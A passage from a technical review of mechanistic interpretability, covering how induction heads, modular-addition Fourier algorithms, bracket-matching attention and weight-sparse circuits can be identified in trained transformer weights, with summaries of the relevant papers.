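No entry is near zero. But if we test the matrix with $u$, $v$ and the vectors perpendicular to them, one of the four products is 1 and the other three are zero. Setting the top left entry to zero would lower the first product, which is the stored link, from 1 to 0.77 and make the other three nonzero.

In this notation, the construction for an induction head is

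$$Q_1=\sum_t p_{t-1}p_t^\top,\qquad Q_2=\sum_a (P_1e_a)\,e_a^\top,$$

together with a $P_2$ that turns each $e_b$ into $o_b$.

Bietti and colleagues trained a simplified network to compare with it. Each sequence in the data had 256 characters, drawn from a set of 65, with transition frequencies taken from Shakespeare. Within a sequence, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character. These pairings changed from sequence to sequence, so the network could learn them only from the context. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, an ordinary two-layer transformer correctly predicted more than 99% of the paired characters after their first occurrence, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

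The simplified version has 128-dimensional embeddings. The embeddings, $P_1$ and the second layer's value matrix stay at their random starting values. The query matrices are fixed at the identity, so each trained key matrix is the transpose of the whole query-key matrix. Training changes $Q_1$, $Q_2$, the second layer's output matrix and a linear feed-forward layer.

Random vectors in 128 dimensions are only roughly perpendicular, so wrong pairs don't score exactly zero. If a matrix stores 65 pairs with equal strength, a wrong pair typically scores about 0.14 in magnitude, compared with about 1 for a right pair. A random starting matrix adds noise of about 0.09, which still leaves the expected sum easy to detect. $Q_1$ has to store more pairs of positions than the embeddings have dimensions, and *Muon Learns Facts Better* describes recent theory for this kind of overloaded memory.

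 The theory that *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) summarises also uses random Gaussian embeddings.

### Recall, and the order of learning

To score a trained matrix $\hat W$ against the expected set $\mathcal M$ of pairs, Bietti and colleagues count how often the right partner gets the highest score:

$$R=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal M}\mathbb 1\Big\{\arg\max_{j'}\,v_{j'}^\top \hat W u_i=j\Big\}.$$

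Perfect recall doesn't mean that the right position gets most of the attention, because recall ignores how far that position's score exceeds the others. If the right position scores 1 and 255 others score 0, recall is perfect, but softmax gives the right position only 1% of the attention. With a score of 10, it would get 99%. Recall also doesn't show whether the remaining products are small.

Plots of all the products show that the expected diagonal dominates in all three of the trained network's attention matrices, but unevenly. The diagonal is weaker in $Q_1$ for late positions and in $Q_2$ for capital letters, which are rarely triggers. Training strengthens the pairs that occur most often in the data, whereas the construction gives every pair the same strength.

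When a matrix maps fixed input embeddings to fixed output embeddings, the gradient of the usual training loss is a weighted sum of their outer products, whatever the data. The evidence is therefore in which coefficients become large, not in the form of the sum.

To find the order in which the matrices are learned, Bietti and colleagues froze some of them for the first 300 steps. They removed the feed-forward layer and trained only on the predictable characters after triggers. Training $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ did not help until the output matrix had learned its pairs. The output matrix could learn them alone, while attention was still spread evenly over the context, because the right answer always appears in the context and other characters may not. After that, learning $Q_2$ before $Q_1$ was easier than the reverse. Bietti and colleagues also prove that one gradient step on each matrix, in the order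 output matrix, $Q_2$, $Q_1$, can produce the right associations. The proof assumes a single trigger, uniform character frequencies and a simplified flow of information between the layers.

Recall developed similarly in a more ordinary network in which every part was trained, including the embeddings. With four heads per layer, one head copied each token's predecessor, but several heads shared the matching, which made it harder to decide which matrix to test.

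Freezing the embeddings also rules out the possibility that they store what the model learns. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to memorise facts and found that the embeddings stored them, while the feed-forward layer only selected the relevant part of the embedding. When the researchers put new facts into the embeddings in the same format, the unchanged layer retrieved those too. Searching that layer's weights for stored pairs would have missed the facts.

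### Nineteen directions, of which three grow

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) began with a standard two-layer attention-only transformer. Each prompt had eight item-label pairs followed by a query item, drawn from 32 tokens and 32 positions, and the model's vectors had 2,048 dimensions. When they multiplied the trained matrices by the embeddings, the induction head appeared as one strong diagonal or shifted diagonal in each matrix.

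Changing basis reduces the first layer's query-key matrix from about 4.2 million entries to $64\times64=4{,}096$ products. These determine every score because only the 64 token and position embeddings reach the matrix. The other 99.9% of the directions in its weight space do not affect the scores, although almost every individual entry does.

For their proof, they simplified the network so that the useful directions line up with blocks:

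- Each layer has one merged query-key matrix and no value or output matrix.
- Each layer appends what it retrieves to the token instead of adding it, so nothing overlaps.
- Items and labels are random vectors with $D$ entries, drawn anew for every prompt, so the network can't memorise them.
- Each item has a random position vector $p_i$, and its label has $Mp_i$, where $M$ swaps the two halves of a vector. The query has no position.

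A final linear layer predicts the label vector, and training minimises the squared error. The network has $28D^2$ weights. If they all start at zero and each gradient step uses the average over the whole data distribution, only 19 combinations of them ever change:

| Matrix | What the directions link | Number | The one that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Content with content | 1 | None |
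| | Position with position, directly or through $M$ | 2 | $\alpha$: a label attends to its item, through $M$ |
| Second layer | Own or retrieved content of both tokens | 4 | $\beta$: the query's content matches content that the attended token retrieved |
| | Own or retrieved positions, directly or through $M$ | 8 | None |
| Final layer | The prediction with one of four pieces of content | 4 | $\gamma$: the prediction is the content that the second layer retrieved |

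The proof uses the fact that applying the same rotation or reflection $E$ to all items and labels leaves their distribution unchanged. The average gradient $G$ of a content-to-content block therefore stays the same, but the transformation also turns it into $E^\top GE$, so $G = E^\top GE$. Taking $E$ to be sign flips and swaps of coordinates then shows that $G$ is a multiple of the identity, as in the one-layer theorem for value prediction. Flipping the sign of only the positions shows that blocks linking content to positions have zero average gradient. For positions, only rotations compatible with $M$ are allowed, so the gradient can also include a multiple of $M$.

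Blocks are too coarse a unit, as the position-to-position block of the first layer shows. For $D=16$, this block has 256 directions. The theorem leaves two of them, the identity and $M$, and the induction head uses only $M$. The block is therefore active even though its other 255 directions contribute nothing to the mechanism.

Muşat and colleagues identified the three important directions by their size at the end of training. They then trained the network again with the other 16 fixed at zero, and the loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly sooner. The three directions are therefore enough for the network to learn the task. The experiment doesn't measure how much the fully trained network relies on the other 16. Measuring that would require removing them after training.

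Like the blocks that stay at their initial values, the 16 + 3 directions depend on the starting point. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, which extends the result to more tasks, layers and heads. They prove that weights inside the small subspace stay there during training, but they only observe that weights starting outside move towards it. When several circuits could solve the task, the starting weights determined which one the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes.

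### Why longer prompts delay the induction head

With only the three directions trainable, Muşat and colleagues prove that they reach the value 1/2 in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. For $N$ item-label pairs, the time for $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ in proportion to $N^2$. The theorem assumes infinitely small steps, a start at zero, perpendicular inputs of length 1 and a query that always refers to the last pair. For long prompts, and until attention begins to concentrate, the paper's equations simplify to

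$$\dot\gamma\approx\frac{1-\gamma}{N},\qquad \dot\beta\approx\frac{\gamma\,e^{\alpha}}{2N^2},\qquad \dot\alpha\approx\beta\,\dot\beta,$$

where the dot denotes the rate of change.

At first, attention returns the average of the whole context, and the right label makes up about $1/(2N)$ of that average, so the gradient for $\gamma$ is proportional to $1/N$. Learning $\beta$ is slower because two small effects multiply. The label contains only a faint copy of its item, and a slightly higher score shifts little attention. $\alpha$ has almost no gradient until $\beta$ has grown. Solving the simplified equations gives learning times of about $0.69N$ for $\gamma$, $0.96N^2$ for $\beta$ and $1.71N^2$ for $\alpha$.

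The threshold of 1/2 is somewhat arbitrary. With 16 pairs, when $\alpha$ reaches 1/2, the query still gives the right label only 3.3% of its attention, compared with 3.1% under uniform attention, so the induction head doesn't work yet. But the same equations predict that attention suddenly concentrates at about $2.5N^2$, so the quadratic growth doesn't depend on the threshold. In the experiments, which used a threshold of 0.1 for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the measured times also followed a quadratic curve.

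Bietti and colleagues found the same order with a different loss and architecture: the output first, then the matching, then the copying of predecessors. Trained weights also match hand-written ones in a related task, estimating which token follows a given context. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) reports that the trained second-layer matrix has the same blocks of shifted diagonals as the hand-written one.

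### Formulas for weights trained on natural text

The data in these experiments are artificial and highly symmetric. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for weights trained on ordinary text. The paper's attention-only transformer gives each word its own coordinate, so the rows and columns of every weight matrix except the position weights correspond to words.

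The formulas use statistics of the training text. The output matrix is approximately $s\eta B$ after $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, where

$$B_{ij}=\Pr(i)\Big(\Pr(j\mid i)-\frac1V\Big)$$

measures how much more often word $j$ follows word $i$ than it would if all $V$ words were equally likely. The value matrices combine $B$ with a second table, which records which words tend to occur anywhere earlier in the text, such as "pond" before "fish". The query-key matrices score how well one word predicts what will follow another. These three kinds of matrices grow roughly as the first, second and fourth power of $s\eta$, so here too the output comes first and attention last.

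To test this, Im and colleagues trained three layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They measured the cosine between each trained matrix and its formula. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data. At ten times that rate, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and still above 0.7 after 100, by which point the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

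This agreement extends far beyond the theorem, whose conditions cover only the first five steps at the lower learning rate, while the experiment took about 3,200. Even in those five steps, the theorem guarantees very little about the query-key matrices, because its error bound is, by a rough estimate, hundreds of times larger than the predicted weights. The support for the query-key formula is therefore almost entirely experimental.

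A high cosine also doesn't mean that the matching part matters. In the network trained at the higher rate, Im and colleagues removed the component of one matrix at a time that lay along its formula:

| Matrix | Loss after removal (5.349 before) |
|---|---|
| Query-key, by layer | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value, by layer | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Output | 8.287 |

The query-key matrices still align largely with the predicted direction, but removing that direction from one layer at a time has almost no effect. This test may understate the direction's role, since the theorem gives all layers the same formulas and one layer could make up for another. Identical formulas also can't describe an induction head, which needs its two layers to do different things.

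The researchers also examined the language model Pythia-1.4B during its first 512 training steps. They averaged the query-key products over all heads in a layer, expressed them in terms of words, and compared their covariance matrices with those of the formulas. Agreement was strong early on, except in the first layer, and then faded, starting with the earlier layers. This comparison is looser than the one on TinyStories. For example, a matrix and its negative have the same covariance matrix, so the comparison can't distinguish attending to a word from avoiding it.

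### Choosing the basis before looking for zeros

As with blocks, a direction is inert if removing the matrix's component along it leaves the output on the task unchanged. But what counts as "near zero" now depends on the chosen basis, and a poor choice can hide the structure, as in the two-dimensional example, where all four entries were active.

Zeros in a basis chosen to suit the matrix are not evidence of an algorithm, because the singular value decomposition gives every matrix, even one filled with random numbers, an input basis and an output basis in which it is diagonal. The basis has to come from somewhere else, such as the embeddings, the symmetries of the task or statistics of the training text.

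Even then, part of the basis may have to come from the trained network. Testing $Q_2$ for an induction head requires the directions in which the first layer writes its copies, and these depend on $P_1$. The test can still fail, because the expected pairing of each token with its own copy is fixed in advance. The natural units of the input also don't always provide the right basis. In modular addition, the structure appears only after combining the number tokens into waves of different frequencies, the Fourier basis.

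## Bracket matching and modular addition: algorithms that do not appear as blocks

Comparing trained matrices with an expected pattern fails for both modular addition and bracket matching, but for different reasons. The weights of a network trained on modular addition have a clear structure once we write them as sums of sines and cosines. Networks trained on bracket matching can solve the task with very different attention patterns, so there may be no particular structure to find in any basis.

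### Addition as rotation

In modular addition, sums wrap around as on a clock face, so 8 + 6 is 2 with modulus 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer softmax transformer to add modulo 113. The network takes two numbers and an equals sign as input, and predicts the sum at the equals sign. It has four attention heads and a feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these, but it answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called grokking.

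The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights treats each number as an angle. For modulus $p$ and frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/p$, and the embedding stores the cosine and sine of this angle. The attention and feed-forward layers add the two angles with the identities

$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\sin w_kb,$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\sin w_kb.$$

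The last matrices give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is right.

For example, with modulus 5 and frequency 1, each number n corresponds to an angle of 72n degrees, so 3 has cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 has cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the angle for 2, which equals 3 + 4 modulo 5.

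| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but at modulus 113 the best wrong answer would score only 0.0015 lower. Using several frequencies widens the gap because their waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

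### Dense in numbers, sparse in waves

With one frequency, the embedding for modulus 5 has one column per number:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31\\0&0.95&0.59&-0.59&-0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

Nine of the matrix's ten entries are nonzero, and rotating the network's internal space would usually make the tenth nonzero too. The Fourier transform replaces the five numbers with five waves: a constant, and a cosine and a sine for each of the frequencies 1 and 2. Each row then has a single nonzero entry, and the three columns for the constant and frequency 2 are zero. Those columns stay zero however we rotate the internal space.

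The trained embedding has sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network mainly use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that maps the neurons to the 113 output scores is built mostly from the same five frequencies. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its norm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the neuron's variance. The five waves $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ together explain 95% of the variance in the output scores.

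Nanda and colleagues then tested this description by removing parts of the computation:

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Output scores replaced by the five fitted waves | $4.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| Only the key frequencies kept in the output scores | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Neuron activations reduced to the ten directions | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| The ten directions removed from the activations | 5.27 |

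A uniform guess would have a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing everything else at once slightly improves the network's performance. This is strong evidence that the remaining components have no effect on this task, or even slightly hurt performance.

The Fourier basis comes from the task, because adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the answer unchanged, and shifting the numbers changes only the phase of a wave. The zeros are therefore evidence of an algorithm. But the task doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses, so a construction for comparison has to leave them unspecified. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such features emerge in two-layer networks by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some components an advantage over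 others.

In the right basis, changes are also visible before test performance improves. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the test loss hardly changed, but the loss computed from the key frequencies alone began to fall. The test loss then fell suddenly, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

Attention scores are also periodic in the input numbers. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) shows a trained query-key matrix shaped like a two-dimensional cosine.

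### Multiplication needs a different Fourier basis

Researchers who used the ordinary Fourier transform had concluded that networks trained on modular multiplication need all frequencies. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this conclusion to the choice of basis. For a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2 to the powers 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 2, which gives 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2¹ = 2.

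Nguyen used Nanda and colleagues' architecture and settings to train a network on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out 0. In the ordinary Fourier basis, no frequency stood out in the embedding, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its energy at a single frequency. Nguyen then wrote each number as a power of one fixed number modulo 113 and sorted them by exponent. In this order, the embedding had four strong frequencies, and 496 neurons met the 85% threshold. Using powers of a different number would only relabel the frequencies, so the sparsity doesn't depend on that choice.

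The structure appeared for about 80% of random seeds, with key frequencies that varied between seeds. Nguyen's evidence is the pattern in the weights and activations. It does not include removal tests like those for addition, so it is less conclusive about what the network uses.

### The clock and the pizza

Finding the right basis doesn't settle which algorithm a network runs in it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention appeared to run the algorithm described above, which they call the clock. In another network they held attention constant. Its embeddings also formed circles, but it worked with the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle:

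$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos x+\cos y\\ \sin x+\sin y\end{pmatrix}=\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{x+y}{2}\\ \sin\frac{x+y}{2}\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=w_ka,\; y=w_kb.$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. Each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, hence the name pizza. To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, compute absolute values easily, whereas the clock has to multiply its inputs. The two algorithms give different scores:

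$$\text{clock: }\cos w_k(a+b-c),\qquad \text{pizza: }\Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

Modulo 5, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. At frequency 1, the clock algorithm scores the right answer 1 each time, while the pizza algorithm scores it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. If two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the pizza score is close to 0. A pizza network therefore needs several circles. Zhong and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 32.8% with one circle left in its embedding and 91.4% with three.

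When single circles in the constant-attention network were isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's output scores. The clock formula still explained 75%, so a moderately good fit is weak evidence for either algorithm. Among networks trained with a mixture of constant and learned attention, raising the share of learned attention caused a sharp switch from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

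Many runs fitted neither description. Among networks that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and at most 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Others had embeddings that lay along lines or more complicated curves. However, the criterion for circular embeddings requires nearly pure waves in the first four principal components, so it would also reject a network whose components mix two frequencies.

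*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders under several moduli.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the networks directly, treating all neurons with the same frequency as one group. Before the ReLU, each neuron in the first layer receives approximately

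$$\cos(w_ka+\phi)+\cos(w_kb+\phi').$$

If $\phi=\phi'$ for every neuron in a group, the group depends only on the midpoint, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, the group keeps the cosine and sine of both numbers. In the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in such a group, so both networks start from the midpoint.

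Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each type. Neurons in the clock and pizza architectures responded most strongly to almost the same inputs, mostly pairs with $a$ close to $b$. The difference was small but statistically significant. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than summed, retained all four numbers.

This makes it hard to maintain that the published clock network follows the clock formula from the first layer on. But its outputs do differ from the pizza network's. On Zhong and colleagues' scale, where 1 means that the right answer's score doesn't depend on the distance between the inputs, the clock network scores 0.85 and the pizza network 0.17. The evidence now suggests that the networks share their first steps and differ in degree. Both studies rely on circles and frequencies to compare the networks, so the dispute is about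 what happens within the Fourier basis.

### Bracket matching and the expected stack

In a balanced string of brackets, every closing bracket matches the most recent unmatched open bracket. "[()]" is balanced and "([)]" isn't. The set of balanced strings is called a Dyck language. It is bounded if the nesting can't exceed a certain depth.

A programmer would match brackets with a stack, adding each open bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) reported that trained attention maps were compatible with a stack. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proved that a two-layer softmax transformer can generate bounded Dyck languages. In the natural stack-like solution, the first layer computes each bracket's depth, and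 the second attends to the last unmatched open bracket.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, dispute that training usually leads there. They call a method myopic if it examines one head or matrix at a time. They first ask what all optimal two-layer networks must have in common, assuming that the first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth.

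### The balance condition

A matched pair has no influence on which bracket should close next, so its two messages should cancel. With softmax, and up to a common factor that the following normalisation removes, each message is the exponential of an attention score times a value vector. Cancellation requires opposite value vectors and a fixed ratio between the two attention weights. The difference between the scores of the open bracket and its partner must therefore be the same whichever closing bracket is attending. Write $e_o$ and $e_c$ for the first layer's outputs at a matched pair, and $e_j$ and $e_l$ for its outputs at any two closing brackets. The balance condition on the second layer's query-key matrix is then

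$$(e_o-e_c)^\top Q\,(e_j-e_l)=0.$$

Wen and colleagues prove that a matched pair's messages must cancel. Their proof inserts the same pair into a string repeatedly, which doesn't change the right prediction. If the messages didn't cancel, they would accumulate until they outweighed the unmatched bracket that determines the answer, and a long enough string would produce an error. The proof assumes that the network is optimal at every length and that every bracket contributes a nonzero value vector. Conversely, any $Q$ that satisfies the cancellation condition can be part of an optimal network if the first layer's outputs are linearly independent and a six-layer feed-forward network follows the attention.

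With two bracket types and depth four, six kinds of closing bracket attend to 16 kinds of bracket, which makes 96 scores. The condition imposes 40 independent equations on these scores, leaving 56 free.

One solution is $Q=0$, which gives uniform attention. Suppose "[" at depth 1 contributes the vector $u$, "(" at depth 2 contributes $v$, and the matching ")" contributes $-v$. After "[()", the vectors add up to $u$, so the feed-forward network can predict "]". A stack-like head would attend only to "[" and also get $u$. With several open brackets, uniform attention returns the sum of all their vectors, and the feed-forward network picks out the one at the current depth.

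Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention and no position information can generate strings of any length. Networks they trained with uniform attention exceeded 99% accuracy. The second layer's $Q$ is entirely zero here, so it has none of the large entries that a reader expecting a stack would look for.

The uniqueness theorem for softmax layers doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the attention layer's output is fixed. In bracket matching only the final prediction is fixed, and the feed-forward network can turn different attention outputs into the same prediction.

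For imperfect networks, Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version, in which the uncancelled part of a matched pair must shrink in proportion to $1/N$ for strings of length $N$. With their two bracket types, depth four and equal chances of opening and closing, it applies only to strings of length 33 or more, and at length 33 it requires a loss below $10^{-39}$, which is far from practice. The case for varied solutions in ordinary networks therefore depends on experiments.

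### Why one matrix can mislead

A second theorem, about transformer weights in general, starts with a randomly weighted transformer that has four times as many layers as a target transformer and is somewhat wider. With high probability, setting some of its weights to zero makes it closely approximate the target. The proof uses two random layers for each target layer and prunes the rest so that they pass on their input almost unchanged.

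These pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network, so for any matrix a reader picks, two pruned networks can have identical entries in that matrix and still compute different functions. The result shows that such networks can exist, but not which matrices training produces. It also doesn't apply to a reader who has all the matrices, as in the regression experiments, where the comparison covered the whole network.

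### Attention patterns after training

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. Every network predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. Most attention patterns were not stack-like, and they changed with the random seed, the learning rate and the position encoding.

One measure of how much two networks' attention patterns differ is the sum of squared differences between them on a 16-bracket string. Averaged over 40 random starts, it was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Random patterns spread attention widely and so can't differ much, which means that a value near 2.85 does not indicate a large difference. If each network put all its attention on a single token, and the two tokens were different, the networks would differ by 2 for every attending token. In other experiments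 the average reached 14.5, mainly because some networks attended to the current position and others to the start of the string.

With the restricted first layer that the theorem assumes, the average for one type of embedding was only 0.24. Training therefore repeatedly found similar solutions in the setting where the theorem proves that many exist, though other embeddings and learning rates gave different patterns.

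Attention that looks meaningful can also be irrelevant to the task. In networks trained to copy a string of brackets, some heads attended mostly to closing brackets. This doesn't help with copying, which the residual additions can do without any attention.

The trained networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then added a regulariser, a term in the loss that penalises any change in the predictions when a few nested, fully matched pairs are put in front of a string. This regulariser enforces a property of the function the network computes, without prescribing any attention pattern. It reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. When they repeated the experiment on strings that could end with unmatched brackets, violations no longer correlated with performance, but the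 regulariser still helped.

### Reading the whole network

Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict research that reconstructs a complete circuit in a particular network. The modular addition analysis is an example, since it follows the computation from the embedding to the output. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues automate this kind of analysis and apply it to brackets in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026).

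They translate a trained transformer into a program in which every variable refers to tokens or positions, much like the products with embeddings used for induction heads. The translation is exact if a linear map can replace each normalisation step. The first version can be enormous, so they remove every part that the output doesn't need and replace learned matrices with simple ones where possible. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. They count a program as successful if it reproduces all of the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

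For one type of bracket and a maximum depth of four, the result has four lines. Uniform attention computes the shares of start symbols, open brackets and closing brackets so far. The feed-forward layer then compares them:

- An open bracket may follow if the surplus of open over closed brackets is less than four times the number of start symbols, which is one.
- A closing bracket may follow if there is a surplus.
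- The string may end if there is none.

We can learn almost nothing about the algorithm from attention alone, but we can read it clearly once we include the feed-forward layer. For depths 2 and 12, the networks gave opening and closing brackets unequal attention weights and used more complicated versions of the same count. For depth 3, the method failed because a linear map could not replace the normalisation.

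This only partly answers Wen and colleagues, because a network can match a single type of bracket by counting, without remembering which type is open. The method also depends on how well a network generalises to strings longer than those in training. It worked for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which networks did so, and for none of the three on which they didn't. Without the regulariser, Wen and colleagues' networks generalised poorly to longer strings, so they may also be hard to decompile.

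A successful analysis also doesn't have to be the only one. Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs from two networks that copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. Méloux and colleagues found that even a single algorithm can match different subspaces of the same network, so a match doesn't show where in the network the algorithm runs.

Larger networks may also contain readable bracket circuits. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language, but doesn't compare it with the known constructions. It is still unclear whether that circuit works like a stack.

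## Networks trained so that most weights are exactly zero

In most of the cases so far, researchers trained a network normally and then worked out which weights mattered. They can also force most weights to be exactly zero during training and read only those that remain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) does this with small language models. Two related approaches go further. One restricts every part of the network to operations that translate directly into code, and the other compiles a program into weights without training.

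### How training keeps most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix, including the token embeddings, and set the rest to zero. They kept the same fraction of every matrix, lowering it from 100% to its final value over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. The main part they left dense was a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store the frequencies of token pairs.

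A weight at zero still receives a gradient, so it can become nonzero again. But it starts from zero at every step, so a single update must make it larger than some weight that would otherwise be kept. A weight that would help only after many small updates can therefore stay at zero.

The limit on nonzero entries also removes much of the freedom in choosing a head's separate factors. In the earlier 2-by-2 example of a change of basis, the query and key matrices together have three nonzero entries before the change and five after it. Sparse training favours versions with fewer nonzero entries, so the separate matrices become easier to read. Rotating the model's whole internal space would usually turn zeros into nonzero entries too.

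Another advantage of sparse models, according to Gao's post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, is that they have no interference weights. These are weights in a dense model that link unrelated features only because the features share neurons or directions.

### Pruning a model down to one circuit

Even a sparse model has too many weights to read at once, so Gao and colleagues look for the part, or circuit, that performs one task. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each node in a circuit is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to the token vector, and each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

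To find the circuit, the method gives every node a trainable number and keeps the node if its number is positive. Training adjusts these numbers to lower the task loss plus a penalty for each remaining node. Switching a node on or off has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. It freezes each discarded node at its average value over the pretraining data. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token.

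The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening quote, and a later attention head uses one as its key and the other as its value:

| Attended token | Quote detector (key) | Quote type (value) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single quote | Positive | Negative |
| Other tokens | Near zero | Near zero |

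The last token's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type. Suppose the quote scores 5 and 20 other tokens score 0, and the quote's value is 1 or −1. The quote then gets 88% of the attention, and the head returns 0.88 or −0.88. With uniform attention, the output would have the same sign but be much weaker, at 0.05 or −0.05.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the query is constant on general Python code. Replacing it with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant accounts for about 82% of the channel's effect. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network, so these neurons and channels may also take part in other tasks.

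Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Like the bracket program in the previous section, it has a head that attends uniformly. This head averages an open-bracket signal over the context, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. The explanation therefore predicts errors on long nested lists, and the full model did close such lists incorrectly.

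### Circuit size, compute and the remaining weights

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Gao and colleagues mainly measure circuit size by counting edges, which favours sparse models. For example, ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense network, but only about ten if one weight in ten is nonzero.

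*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on models of simple English stories, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, but it varies between tasks.

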